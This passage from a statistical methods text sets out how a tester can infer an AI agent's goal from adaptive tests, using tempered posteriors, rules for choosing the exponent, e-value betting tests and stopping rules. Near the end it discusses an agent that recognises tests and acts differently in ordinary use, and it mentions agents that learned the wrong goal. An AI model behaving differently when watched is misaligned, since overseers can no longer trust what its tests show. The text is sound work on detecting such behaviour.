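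Grünwald and van Ommen themselves raise a more basic objection, which is that tempering doesn't help if the prior gives too little probability to good hypotheses. Here the prior gives "move right" no probability at all. They add that SafeBayes is mostly useful as a diagnostic when the aim is to understand a phenomenon, which is closer to what a goal tester wants. In their view, an η well below 1 means the model can't be right and may need changing.

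The exponent SafeBayes chooses is also an unreliable diagnostic for a missing goal. In one set of their simulations, the model was correct and the true coefficients were drawn from the experimenter's own prior, yet SafeBayes usually chose 1/2 or 1/4. The predictions suffered little, but a tester who took such a value as proof of a missing goal would have been wrong. The opposite error occurs in the six-test record, where η = 1 even though no correct goal is on the list.

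## Other ways to set the exponent for an agent's goals

SafeBayes picks the exponent at which the candidates, taken one at a time, predict best. With C and W that was η = 1, although both were wrong. Other rules choose η by, for example, how much information an observation should carry or how often a 95% interval contains its target. Most of them start from a finished data set. Barlas and colleagues say that very few rules suit experimental design, where the experimenter has to choose η before she has any data.

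### Matching the information in an observation

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, set η so that one real observation yields as much information under tempering, on average, as Bayes' rule would expect if the model were right. They measure information by slopes. For an unknown quantity θ, take the slope of the log likelihood with respect to θ, square it, and average over the prior. Call the result Δ(y). Tempering multiplies the slope by η and the information by η², so

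η² = (average Δ(y) if the best-fitting θ were true) ÷ (average Δ(y) in the real data)

Data that are more scattered than the model allows make the denominator larger and η smaller.

The correction can be too weak. In one of their examples, the counts have mean 3.33 and variance 14.44, but the model is a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Their formula gives η ≈ 0.68, but η would have to be 3.33/14.44, or 0.23, for the posterior's width to match how much its centre actually varies from one dataset to another. In another example, the model's variance is fixed at 1 when the true variance is 5, and the prior for the mean has a variance of 100. The right exponent is 0.2, but the formula gives about 0.98. This prior is so wide that most values of θ are far from the data, where the slope is steep with or without the extra scatter.

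A list of goals has no slopes, because nothing lies between "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall". Holmes and Walker also tried a version that measures information by KL divergence, which works on a list. For C and W at even odds, it returns η = 1 for every agent. A visit to the coin changes the probabilities by as much as a visit to the wall, so the average information is the same whatever the agent does.

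### Matching the spread of a bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary with fresh data by resampling or reweighting the data at hand. In *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017) repeatedly give the observations random weights and find the parameter value that minimizes the weighted loss. They then choose η so that, in large samples, the Gibbs posterior carries the same amount of information as the distribution of those values.

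With one unknown, let J be the average curvature of the loss at the best-fitting value and I the average squared slope there. After n observations the Gibbs posterior has a variance of about 1/(ηnJ), while the best-fitting estimate varies between data sets with a variance of about I/(nJ²). The two are equal when

η = J / I

If the loss is the log loss and the model is right, I equals J and the rule gives Bayes' rule.

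This could help a tester who wants to estimate a continuous quantity, such as the weight an agent puts on coins. Suppose each episode has four forks, which she counts as four observations, but the agent always repeats its first choice. The curvature for a whole episode is then four times that for one fork, and the squared slope is sixteen times as large, so η = 1/4. If she computes J and I from single forks, she gets η = 1, which doesn't correct for the repeated choices. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) describes a related rule, with a version for clustered observations like these.

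With several unknowns, J and I are matrices, and one number can't match them in every direction. Lyddon and colleagues match a single summary of the two distributions. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a family of formulas that includes theirs. It proves that one simple member, the sum of J's diagonal entries divided by the sum of I's, never gives a larger η than theirs. Tanaka's rule instead sets η for one chosen quantity, so the exponent that gives an honest interval for the weight on coins may be wrong for the weight on keys.

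### Calibrating coverage

Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, aim directly at honest intervals. A 95% *credible region* contains 95% of the posterior probability. Its *coverage* is how often, over repeated data sets, it contains the best-fitting value. Their procedure adjusts η until the two percentages agree:

1. Draw a few hundred bootstrap samples from the data, with replacement.
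2. At the current η, compute the credible region for each sample.
3. Count how often the region contains the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the unknown best-fitting value.
4. Raise η if the share is above 95%, lower it if the share is below, and repeat until they agree.

The procedure assumes independent observations from one distribution, and a posterior that concentrates on the right value at each fixed η. In Tanaka's experiments it took a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posterior fits, whereas Tanaka's own rule needs about two. Onizuka notes that it must be repeated for each coverage level, so a tester who wants both 95% and 99% regions may end up with two different posteriors.

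Wu and Martin compared this procedure with SafeBayes and with the rules of Holmes and Walker and of Lyddon and colleagues. In one set of simulations, they fitted a four-coefficient regression that assumed the same error variance for every observation, although the true variance depended on one predictor. In the severe version, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the lowest 5% of that predictor's values, 0.1 for the middle values and 1 for the highest 5%. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions over 1,000 data sets, with the average η in brackets.

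| Rule | Mild, 100 observations | Severe, 100 observations | Severe, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 95% (0.95) | 98% (0.54) | 95% (0.53) |
| SafeBayes | 94% (0.92) | 87% (0.75) | 84% (0.78) |
| Information matching | 93% (1.00) | 80% (0.94) | 81% (0.89) |
| Bootstrap matching | 89% (1.18) | 38% (2.45) | 69% (1.25) |

Bootstrap matching did worst in the severe version, presumably because it inverts an estimate that depends on about five very noisy observations in every hundred. All four rules gave the same average error in the estimated coefficients, so η changed the width of the posterior but hardly moved its centre.

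No rule for setting the exponent helps much when the posterior is centred on the wrong value. Wu and Martin also used logistic regression to estimate the threshold on a medical measure above which patients tend to report feeling better, when the real response curve was not logistic. In the worst case, coverage under Syring and Martin's procedure fell from 74% with 100 patients to 24% with 400, because the posterior was narrowing around the wrong threshold. Coverage under the other rules was between 23% and 29% with 400 patients.

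Wu and Martin then dropped the logistic model and scored each threshold by how many patients it misclassified. With 400 patients, coverage calibration chose an average η of 0.23 and reached 96% coverage, while SafeBayes chose 0.96 and reached 62%. The two matching rules can't be used here because they need derivatives, which this loss doesn't have. A tester with the wrong model of her agent could reasonably conclude that choosing a better loss would help more than choosing a better exponent.

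### What these rules do with a list of goals

When the candidate goals form a list, a credible region is a set of goals from that list. With C and W, the 95% region contains only the more probable goal if that goal has at least 95% of the probability, and both goals otherwise.

In the six tests from the previous section, the agent visited the coin four times and the wall twice. C leads, so the calibration procedure treats C as the right answer. At any η between 0.54 and 1.06, the region contains C in 98% of bootstrap samples. Just above 1.06, a sample with two more wall visits than coin visits excludes C, and coverage drops to 90%. No exponent gives 95% coverage, so the procedure stays near 1.06, which gives the data slightly more weight than Bayes' rule does.

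With 60 visits to the coin in 100 tests, W leads in only about 2% of bootstrap samples. Coverage is then about 98% however large η is, so the procedure raises η without limit. It works for a continuous quantity because a larger η narrows the interval until it starts to miss. With a list of goals, the region can't get any narrower once it contains only one. The procedure also counts certainty about C, the best-fitting candidate, as a success, even though that is the case a tester worries about.

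Another rule chooses the smallest η at which data simulated from the posterior look like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) shows that this rule can fail even for straight-line models. With Gaussian noise of known variance and a flat prior, the check gives the same result at every η, so the data don't affect the choice. The check has a similar problem with C and W after 60 visits to the coin in 100 tests. That record is far from what either goal predicts, and η only changes how the probability is divided between them, so every η fails. It is useful to know that neither goal fits, but this doesn't help the tester choose an exponent.

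### A bootstrap has to rerun the loop

Adaptive testing causes a further problem for any rule that resamples the data. The ordinary bootstrap varies the outcomes but keeps the tests fixed, even though different outcomes would have led the loop to choose different tests.

In the path and ledge example, the loop keeps running the type of level that favours the leader. Suppose C takes an early lead and the tester ends up running 200 path levels, with the agent going to the coin on 160 of them. If she resamples these outcomes, C comes out ahead in about 99% of samples. But the example is symmetric, so if she restarted the whole loop from even odds and broke ties at random, W would come out ahead half the time. The ordinary bootstrap misses this because it keeps the choice of path levels fixed.

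A valid bootstrap starts again from the prior, lets the loop choose a level, draws an outcome for that level, updates, and continues. It therefore needs outcomes for levels that may not have been in the original run. The tester could simulate them, but that requires a model of the agent, and she is unsure how good her model is. If episodes are easy to run, she can rerun the loop on the agent itself a few times. Disagreement between the runs would show that the conclusion depends on early luck, but agreement would be weaker evidence, since the runs could all be wrong in the same way.

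### Learning the exponent from held-out tests

Lee and colleagues give η its own prior and learn it from data. They update the candidates on a training set, then score each η on a separate calibration set. The *product* score adds up the log losses from forecasting each calibration outcome separately, which suits prediction. The *pooled* score takes the log loss of the whole calibration set at once, which suits finding the best-fitting parameter value. As the calibration set grows, the product score usually determines η precisely, while the pooled score leaves a range of plausible values. A tester who prefers the β-divergence as a loss can also use the method to learn its β jointly with η.

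The two scores can disagree completely on a list of goals. Suppose the six tests are the training set, and the agent goes to the coin in 60% of a long calibration set.

With the product score, the best η makes the forecast correct. The forecast is 0.2 + 0.6 × (the probability of C), which equals the correct value of 0.6 when C has a probability of 2/3, at η = 0.25. With the pooled score, C explains the calibration set so much better than W that only C's term matters. The best η therefore gives C the most probability after training. This η is infinite because C led in training, and would have been zero if W had led.

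The product score gives the more sensible answer here, but that answer doesn't hold when the calibration data are added. Lee and colleagues apply the chosen η to the training and calibration data combined, and their experiments support doing so. If the tester does this with 100 calibration tests, 60 of them visits to the coin, the total surplus is 22 and the odds for C are about 2,000 to 1 even at η = 0.25. An exponent chosen to forecast well after six tests is far too large for a record of 106. She would have to recompute η for the longer record, using more held-out tests. Even then, the 2/3 would be the weight on C in the mixture of C and W that best imitates the agent, not the chance that the agent pursues the coin.

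The calibration tests also have to represent the situations she cares about, so she should pick those levels at random instead of using the loop to pick them. The calibration set could easily need more episodes than a 20-episode test.

### An exponent from a worst-case bound

A tester can set η before seeing any data if her losses lie between 0 and 1, as the 0–1 loss and normalised regret do. She can take the value from the theory of *exponential weights*, a method for combining forecasters that uses the same weights as a Gibbs posterior and makes no assumptions about where the data come from.

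Suppose there are K candidates with equal prior probabilities and n planned tests. Before test t, candidate g has posterior probability p_t(g), and A_t is the average loss on that test under these probabilities. Let w_t be the average over all candidates of exp(−η × total loss up to test t), so that w_0 = 1. Each test multiplies w by

w_t / w_(t−1) = Σ p_t(g) exp(−η ℓ_t(g)) ≤ exp(−η A_t + η²/8)

The inequality is *Hoeffding's lemma*, which holds for any losses between 0 and 1. Multiplying over all n tests, and writing A for the sum of the A_t, gives w_n ≤ exp(−ηA + η²n/8). But w_n is an average of K positive terms, so it is at least (1/K) × exp(−η L_best), where L_best is the smallest total loss of any candidate. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

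A − L_best ≤ (ln K)/η + ηn/8

The right-hand side is smallest at

η = √(8 ln K / n)

where it equals √(n ln K / 2). With 4 goals and 50 tests, η is 0.47 and the bound is 5.9.

The argument requires only that the tester fix her probabilities before she sees each outcome, which she does in an adaptive loop. It therefore holds however the tests are chosen. In this respect, the rule suits goal testing better than any rule that assumes independent draws.

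The bound means that if she drew one goal at random from the posterior before each of the 50 tests, her expected total loss would exceed that of the best listed goal by at most 5.9. The guarantee is weak for a short test. If she stopped after 10 tests at the same η, the bound would be 3.5, about a third of the largest possible loss. It also compares her only with the goals on her list and on the levels she ran. If every listed goal does badly, her loss can be close to that of the best one and still be large, and a vague goal such as "touch any object" can still rank first.

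The bound also doesn't make the probabilities reliable. For C and W with the 0–1 loss and 100 planned tests, η is 0.24. When the agent goes to the coin half the time, one of the goals ends with a probability above 95% in about 19% of runs, compared with 76% under Bayes' rule. Because this η falls like 1/√n, the share of such runs levels off at about 21% as the number of planned tests grows, instead of approaching 100%. If the agent goes to the coin 60% of the time and the tester plans about 95 tests, the expected log odds for C correspond to odds of 99 to 1. To prevent that, the exponent would have to fall faster than 1/√n, as the coarsened posterior's does.

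### Estimating the agent's rationality with its goal

Instead of choosing η, the tester can estimate the agent's rationality β, which is how reliably it acts on its goal. She pairs every goal with several values of β and applies Bayes' rule to the pairs. For example, four goals and five values of β give twenty pairs. This suits an adaptive test because the probability of the outcomes under each pair doesn't depend on why she chose the test levels.

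Bobu and colleagues treat a low estimate of β as a sign that the right objective is missing from the hypotheses, but a clumsy agent can also produce a low estimate. The tester may be able to tell the two cases apart by estimating β separately on different kinds of level.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of levels where the coin is beside the wall. With a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure, β is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. When she separates the coin from the wall, the agent goes to the coin 60% of the time, and the best estimate of β under C is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4. A clumsy agent would have a low β in both cases, so the fall from 3.9 to 0.4 suggests a competent agent that wants something else or wants both objects about equally.

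It could also mean that unfamiliar levels confuse the agent. To check this, she can build levels that look equally unfamiliar but keep the coin beside the wall. She also needs a fair number of tests. The standard error of β is about 0.2 after 100 separating tests but about 0.46 after 20, so an estimate of 0.4 from 20 tests would be compatible with values from about 0 to 1.3.

### Calibrating on agents with known goals

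All these rules use only the agent under test, whose goal is unknown, so none of them can check whether a stated 95% is right 95% of the time. Agents with known goals would allow that check. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Collect agents trained to pursue known goals, and write a list of candidates for each one as if its goal were unknown.
2. Remove the true goal from some of the lists.
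3. Run the whole adaptive loop on every agent at several values of η, with the same kinds of level, number of tests and stopping rule as in the real test.
4. Among the runs that end with a goal above 95%, count how often that goal is the true one.
5. Choose the largest η at which the share is at least 95%.

The true goal must stay on some of the lists. If it were missing from all of them, every named goal would be wrong, and the only justified exponent would be zero.

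In the running example, each run repeats the standard test 20 times. The agent goes to the coin 80% of the time when its true goal is C, which is on the list, and 50% of the time when its true goal is missing from the list.

| η | True goal listed: runs that name it | True goal missing: runs that name a goal | Named goals that are right, ¼ of lists incomplete | Named goals that are right, ½ of lists incomplete |
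|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 85% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 26% | 92% | 79% |
| 0.35 | 91% | 12% | 96% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 4% | 98% | 95% |

If a quarter of the lists are incomplete, the tester would choose η = 0.35, and if half are, 0.25. She has to estimate the fraction of incomplete lists from how often her past lists have lacked the right answer. These values also hold only for 20 tests, because a fixed η delays false certainty but doesn't prevent it.

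To show with 95% confidence that the procedure names the right goals at least 95% of the time, she would need 59 correct runs in a row, each on a different agent. AuditBench's 56 language models are an obvious place to start, though some of their implanted behaviours may be habits rather than goals that predict what a model does in new situations. Brown and Young's maze agents are closer to the running example and probably easier to produce in large numbers.

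Training an agent towards a goal doesn't guarantee that it acquires that goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, was trained to reach the coin but learned to move right. The tester would therefore have to verify each planted goal, for instance by training with the coin in random places and then checking the agent on many kinds of level.

Planted goals may also be too easy. A developer who implants a behaviour usually wants it to be clear and consistent, so the agent may follow it more reliably than a goal that arose by accident. When the tester removes a planted goal from the list, she also leaves a kind of gap she has already thought of, whereas "move right" was a surprise. Both differences would make her choose too large an η for a real agent.

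She could reduce the gap by letting some of the calibration agents acquire their goals by accident. She would train them as Langosco and colleagues did, on levels where several goals earn the same reward, and then test each one exhaustively to find out what it pursues. Brown and Young's two-stage training would add agents with mixed preferences. The tests would need to include levels on which the listed goals all agree, like the walk-through wall, because the loop would not select them.

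## When to stop testing and what to report

Suppose the tester has chosen η and will stop as soon as one goal reaches 95% probability. In the running example, the tester stops when one outcome has occurred a certain number of times more than the other, and that number depends on η. Each run in the table starts from even odds.

| η | Surplus needed | Odds under Bayes' rule at that point | Average tests if C is exactly right | Runs that name W when q = 0.6 | Average tests when q = 0.5 |
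|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 to 1 | 5 | 23% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 8 | 12% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 262,144 to 1 | 15 | 3% | 81 |

All three rules end with a stated probability of at least 95%, but the evidence behind it differs by a factor of about 4,000.

At η = 1, if C and W are equally likely beforehand and one of them is exactly right, the figure means that the rule names the right one in 64 runs out of 65. This holds even if testing stops early. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes a simulation by Jeffrey Rouder that drew data from two hypotheses equally often and stopped each run at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended at given odds, the two hypotheses had produced the data in that proportion. But one of the hypotheses under test was always true in the simulation, so the result doesn't cover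 an agent whose goal is missing from the list.

At η = 0.25, the stated probability is too low even when the list is right. The tester reports 96% for a conclusion that would be false about once in 262,000 runs. De Heide and Grünwald argue that many priors are more tools for inference than statements of belief, and should come with instructions about which inferences they support. The same seems true of a tempered posterior.

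The meaning of a posterior probability can also change during a test. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) points out that calibration under optional stopping requires priors that don't depend on when the experimenter stops. An exponent η computed from the planned number of tests causes a similar problem. For two goals and 0–1 loss, the worst-case formula gives an η of 0.24 for 100 planned tests and 0.12 for 400. A surplus of 14 visits to the coin then gives C a probability of 0.96 under the first plan and 0.84 under the second, so a tester who extends the test and recomputes η can lose a conclusion she had already reached.

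### A bet against one candidate

The posterior probabilities of the two goals add up to one for every value of η, so the tester cannot use them to reject both goals. The tester needs a second calculation to evaluate each goal separately.

An *e-value* is the payoff of a bet against a hypothesis. The bet costs 1, never pays less than zero, and has an expected payoff of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) develops a theory of hypothesis testing from this definition. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a payoff of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because a larger chance would push the expected payoff above 1. A large payoff is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, and a tester who rejects whenever the payoff is 20 or more will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

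One way to build the bet is to divide a rival forecast by the candidate's own prediction. Suppose the tester forecasts outcome y with probability r(y) and the candidate predicts p(y). If the candidate is right, the expected payoff is

Σ p(y) × r(y)/p(y) = Σ r(y) = 1

The forecast r doesn't have to be correct. A poor forecast only makes the bet less likely to win when the candidate is wrong.

A tester with no particular rival in mind can put a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the agent's true rate of going to the coin. After k visits to the coin in n tests, she forecasts another visit with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for the first test. The first bet against C multiplies her stake by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the agent goes to the coin and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it goes to the wall. After each test, she updates her forecast and stakes the whole payoff on the next one.

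The product has a simple form. The uniform prior makes every number of coin visits from 0 to n equally probable, so

e-value against C = [1/(n + 1)] ÷ (the probability under C of exactly k visits in n tests)

and the e-value against W is the same with W's probability in the denominator.

### One run of the example

Here is one possible record of 40 standard tests.

| Tests | Coin | Wall | C at η = 1 | C at η = 0.25 | E-value against C | E-value against W |
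|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 97 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 550 |
| 30 | 16 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 48 | 770 |
| 40 | 21 | 19 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 380 | 6,100 |

After eight tests the tester can reject W but has no evidence against C, which would produce six visits in eight tests 29% of the time. Bayes' rule already gives C a probability close to 1. The power posterior gives C a lower probability, which is the only reason she would not name C at this point.

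After 40 tests, she can reject both goals, even though the ordinary posterior probability of C is still 94%. The probability of exactly 21 visits is about 6 in 100,000 under C and 1 in 41 under the uniform forecast.

The table also shows why the posterior doesn't reflect this. With even prior odds, the odds for C under Bayes' rule are the e-value against W divided by the e-value against C, which is 16 after 40 tests. Multiplying both e-values by a thousand would leave the odds unchanged. Tempering only raises this ratio to the power η, so it can't recover the information lost in the division.

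The tester can use the smallest e-value on the list, here 380, as evidence that every candidate on it is wrong. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains that an e-value against a set of hypotheses is at most the smallest payoff among bets against its members. She doesn't need a stricter threshold for a longer list, because wrongly rejecting the list requires rejecting the one correct candidate.

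### Free choice of tests and of stopping time

Suppose C is right and the tester's capital is 3. The next bet is fair given everything that has happened, whatever level she runs, so her expected capital after it is still 3. She therefore can't make a series of fair bets favourable by letting the results decide which level comes next or by choosing when to stop.

The second freedom gives a stronger guarantee, *Ville's inequality*. If C is right, the chance that her capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose she always stops when it gets there. Her average final capital is still at most 1, so the chance that she ends with at least 20 can't be more than 1 in 20.

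*Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves the corresponding result for an experimenter who chooses among several data sources. Each bet must be fair for every source, and she must fix it before seeing the outcome. A goal tester meets these conditions if she writes down every candidate's prediction for a level before running it. On path and ledge levels, she can keep a separate running forecast for each type of level and multiply all the payoffs.

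An experimenter who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every observation, and stops once it is low enough, will eventually reject a true hypothesis. E-values avoid this problem, but Grünwald and colleagues point out that they give weaker evidence from the same data. If the tester had fixed 40 tests in advance, the p-value for 21 or fewer visits under C would be about 0.00009. The e-value of 380 guarantees only a p-value of at most 1/380, or about 0.0026.

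A claim about an average over many levels needs more care. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a betting test in which the choice of questions can depend on earlier answers, but the range of allowed bets shrinks if some questions are very unlikely to be chosen. The tester avoids this complication if each candidate predicts behaviour on every level separately.

### A valid test can still be a weak one

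The choice of levels can't cause too many false rejections, but it can stop the tester from rejecting a wrong candidate. In the path and ledge example, if the outcomes match the true rates, the e-value against C reaches 20 after about 120 path levels or about 25 ledge levels, but the loop avoids ledge levels while C leads.

A tester should therefore plan some tests outside the loop, including levels on which all the candidates agree. On the level with the coin at the foot of the walk-through wall, suppose C and W both give a 5% chance that the agent walks through. If the agent follows "move right" and walks through on two runs, the first gives an e-value of 0.5/0.05 = 10 against each goal, and the second raises both e-values to 133, which is enough to reject the list.

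Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, found the same difference between valid and strong tests. They bet against the claim that an AI system performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of inputs. In simulations, an auditor who knew which group the system performed poorly on could reject the claim after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with pre-specified sampling plans often let a flawed system pass. These audits were still valid, but someone could easily mistake a pass for proof that the system was robust.

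A low e-value is likewise not evidence that the agent pursues C. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme example of a bet that always returns exactly 1, which is a valid e-value against any hypothesis but never provides evidence about any of them.

### What the tester has rejected

An e-value of 380 against C is evidence against its predicted rate of 0.8, but the agent could still want the coin and be clumsier than the tester assumed. If she doesn't trust the exact figure, she can let C cover every rate from 0.7 to 0.9 and use the smallest e-value over that range. After 21 visits in 40 tests, this smallest e-value is only 2.9, so she can no longer reject C. If the agent kept going to the coin at about the same rate, with 52 visits in 100 tests, it would be about 150. A wider range makes a rejection more informative about the goal, but it takes more tests to reject C.

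Rejecting both goals also doesn't show which goal is right. If the tester then adds "move right" to the list, she should start its e-value at 1 and update it using only new tests. She chose its predictions after seeing the record, so the old outcomes aren't a fair test of them.

With a Gibbs posterior, the choice of bet depends on what she wants to reject. Dey, Martin and Williams (2024), in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers*, build a test from the loss itself. According to *Multiple Testing in Generalized Universal Inference* (2024), the test's e-values are valid for a small enough η if the strong central condition holds. SafeBayes relies on a similar condition. But the test checks whether a candidate has the smallest expected loss, and some candidate on any list does, so this is another comparison within the list.

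To reject every goal with a loss, she has to say how large the loss may be. Suppose she claims that an agent with goal C has an expected normalised regret of at most 0.2 on every level. Adapting a bet that Chugg and colleagues give for averages of bounded quantities, she can multiply her capital after each test by

1 + λ × (regret − 0.2)

with any λ from 0 to 5 that she fixes before the test. With λ = 1.5 and a regret of 0.5 each time, the factor is 1.45, and her capital passes 20 on the ninth test. This bet doesn't need probabilities for the agent's actions.

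### A stopping rule with three endings

The posterior and the e-values can be combined in one rule. It is a proposal, not an established standard:

- Name a goal if its tempered probability is at least 95%, its e-value has never reached 20, and the planned tests outside the loop are complete.
- Report that the list fails if every candidate's e-value has reached 20 at some point.
- If the budget runs out first, report that the test was inconclusive.

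Tempering is useful here because it gives the e-values time to reject both goals before the posterior reaches 95%. When q is 0.5, the posterior under Bayes' rule reaches 95% after nine tests on average. The e-values need about 20 tests to reject both goals if the outcomes are evenly split, so the rejection would usually come too late. At η = 0.25, the posterior takes 81 tests on average, which usually leaves enough time.

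The margin is smaller when one candidate is nearly right. With q = 0.6, the posterior at η = 0.25 reaches 95% after about 43 tests on average, and the e-value against C reaches 20 after about 45 if the outcomes match the true rate, so either could come first. With q = 0.7, the posterior takes about 22 tests and the e-value about 195, so the tester would almost certainly name C. That may be a reasonable answer if the agent is a clumsy coin-seeker. If it isn't, the tester will probably need a different kind of level to find the mistake before stopping.

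If the tester suspects a rate near 0.5, she may be able to reject both goals sooner by forecasting 0.5 for every test. On an evenly split record, this takes 14 tests instead of 20. She has to choose the forecast before the tests it applies to, and she would learn more slowly if the true rate were far from her guess.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

If η is too small, the tester can use all her tests and still end up close to her prior. At η = 0.1 and even prior odds, 20 tests cannot raise the probability of C to 95%. Even 20 visits to the coin give only 0.94, and the 16 that C predicts on average give 0.84. She can find this out before testing by simulating an agent that behaves exactly as C predicts. If she notices only afterwards, she should compare her result with the ordinary posterior, at η = 1, and look at the e-values. If the ordinary posterior strongly favors one candidate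 and the e-value against that candidate is low, this suggests that η was too small. High e-values against every candidate mean that the problem is the list of candidates.

Confident conclusions that differ between runs are a sign that η is too large. If she restarts the loop four times at η = 1 and stops each run at 95%, their conclusions about the goal differ 88% of the time when q is 0.5 and 64% when q is 0.6, but only 6% when C is exactly right. This check requires few tests, since each run averages roughly five to nine.

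When the goals have unequal priors, the choice of η can change which goal is most probable. If W starts with odds of 10 to 1 over C and the agent then goes to the coin in six of eight tests, the probability of C is 0.96 at η = 1 but 0.29 at η = 0.25, so a report should not give either figure alone.

An agent that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is harder to catch, because its test record can look perfect. Suppose it goes to the coin in 32 of 40 tests, exactly as C predicts, but in only 10 of 20 comparable episodes of ordinary use. If the tester had planned to start a new bet when testing ended, her e-value against C would be 23, but continuing the old bet would give 0.8, because the running forecast and the capital both reflect the 40 earlier tests. If she doesn't know when behaviour might change, she can divide her initial stake among bets that start at different times,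 as Zhou and colleagues do for auditors who need time to find a weakness.

If an agent behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, the test results are a poor guide to what it will do in use, and a smaller η can't correct for that. The difference doesn't prove that the agent recognised the tests, because the episodes may differ in some other way that affects its behaviour.

### What to put in the report

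A short report should let someone else recompute the result and see how much it depends on the tester's choices. The right-hand column shows the template filled in for the 40-test run.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Candidate goals, their predictions and priors | C: coin with probability 0.8. W: coin with probability 0.2. Even odds, fixed before testing |
| Loss | Log loss |
| η and how it was set | 0.25, from agents with known goals, before testing |
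| Choice of tests | One standard level, repeated. No tests outside the loop |
| Stopping rule and budget | The three endings above, with a limit of 40 tests |
| Outcomes | 21 coin, 19 wall, with the full sequence attached |
| Probability of C at several η | 0.94 at η = 1, 0.80 at 0.5, 0.67 at 0.25 |
| E-values and the bet used | 380 against C, 6,100 against W, uniform prior on the coin rate |
| Conclusion | The predictions of both listed goals fail on this level. No goal named |

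In this run, the rule would have ended the test before the fortieth episode, since both e-values had passed 20 by the thirtieth. Continuing doesn't invalidate them, but the tester should report having continued past that point.

If the tester names a goal, she should describe it as "the best supported of the listed goals at η = 0.25, not rejected on these levels". She can call a 95% posterior probability a 95% chance only if tests on agents with known goals have shown that such figures are right about 95% of the time.
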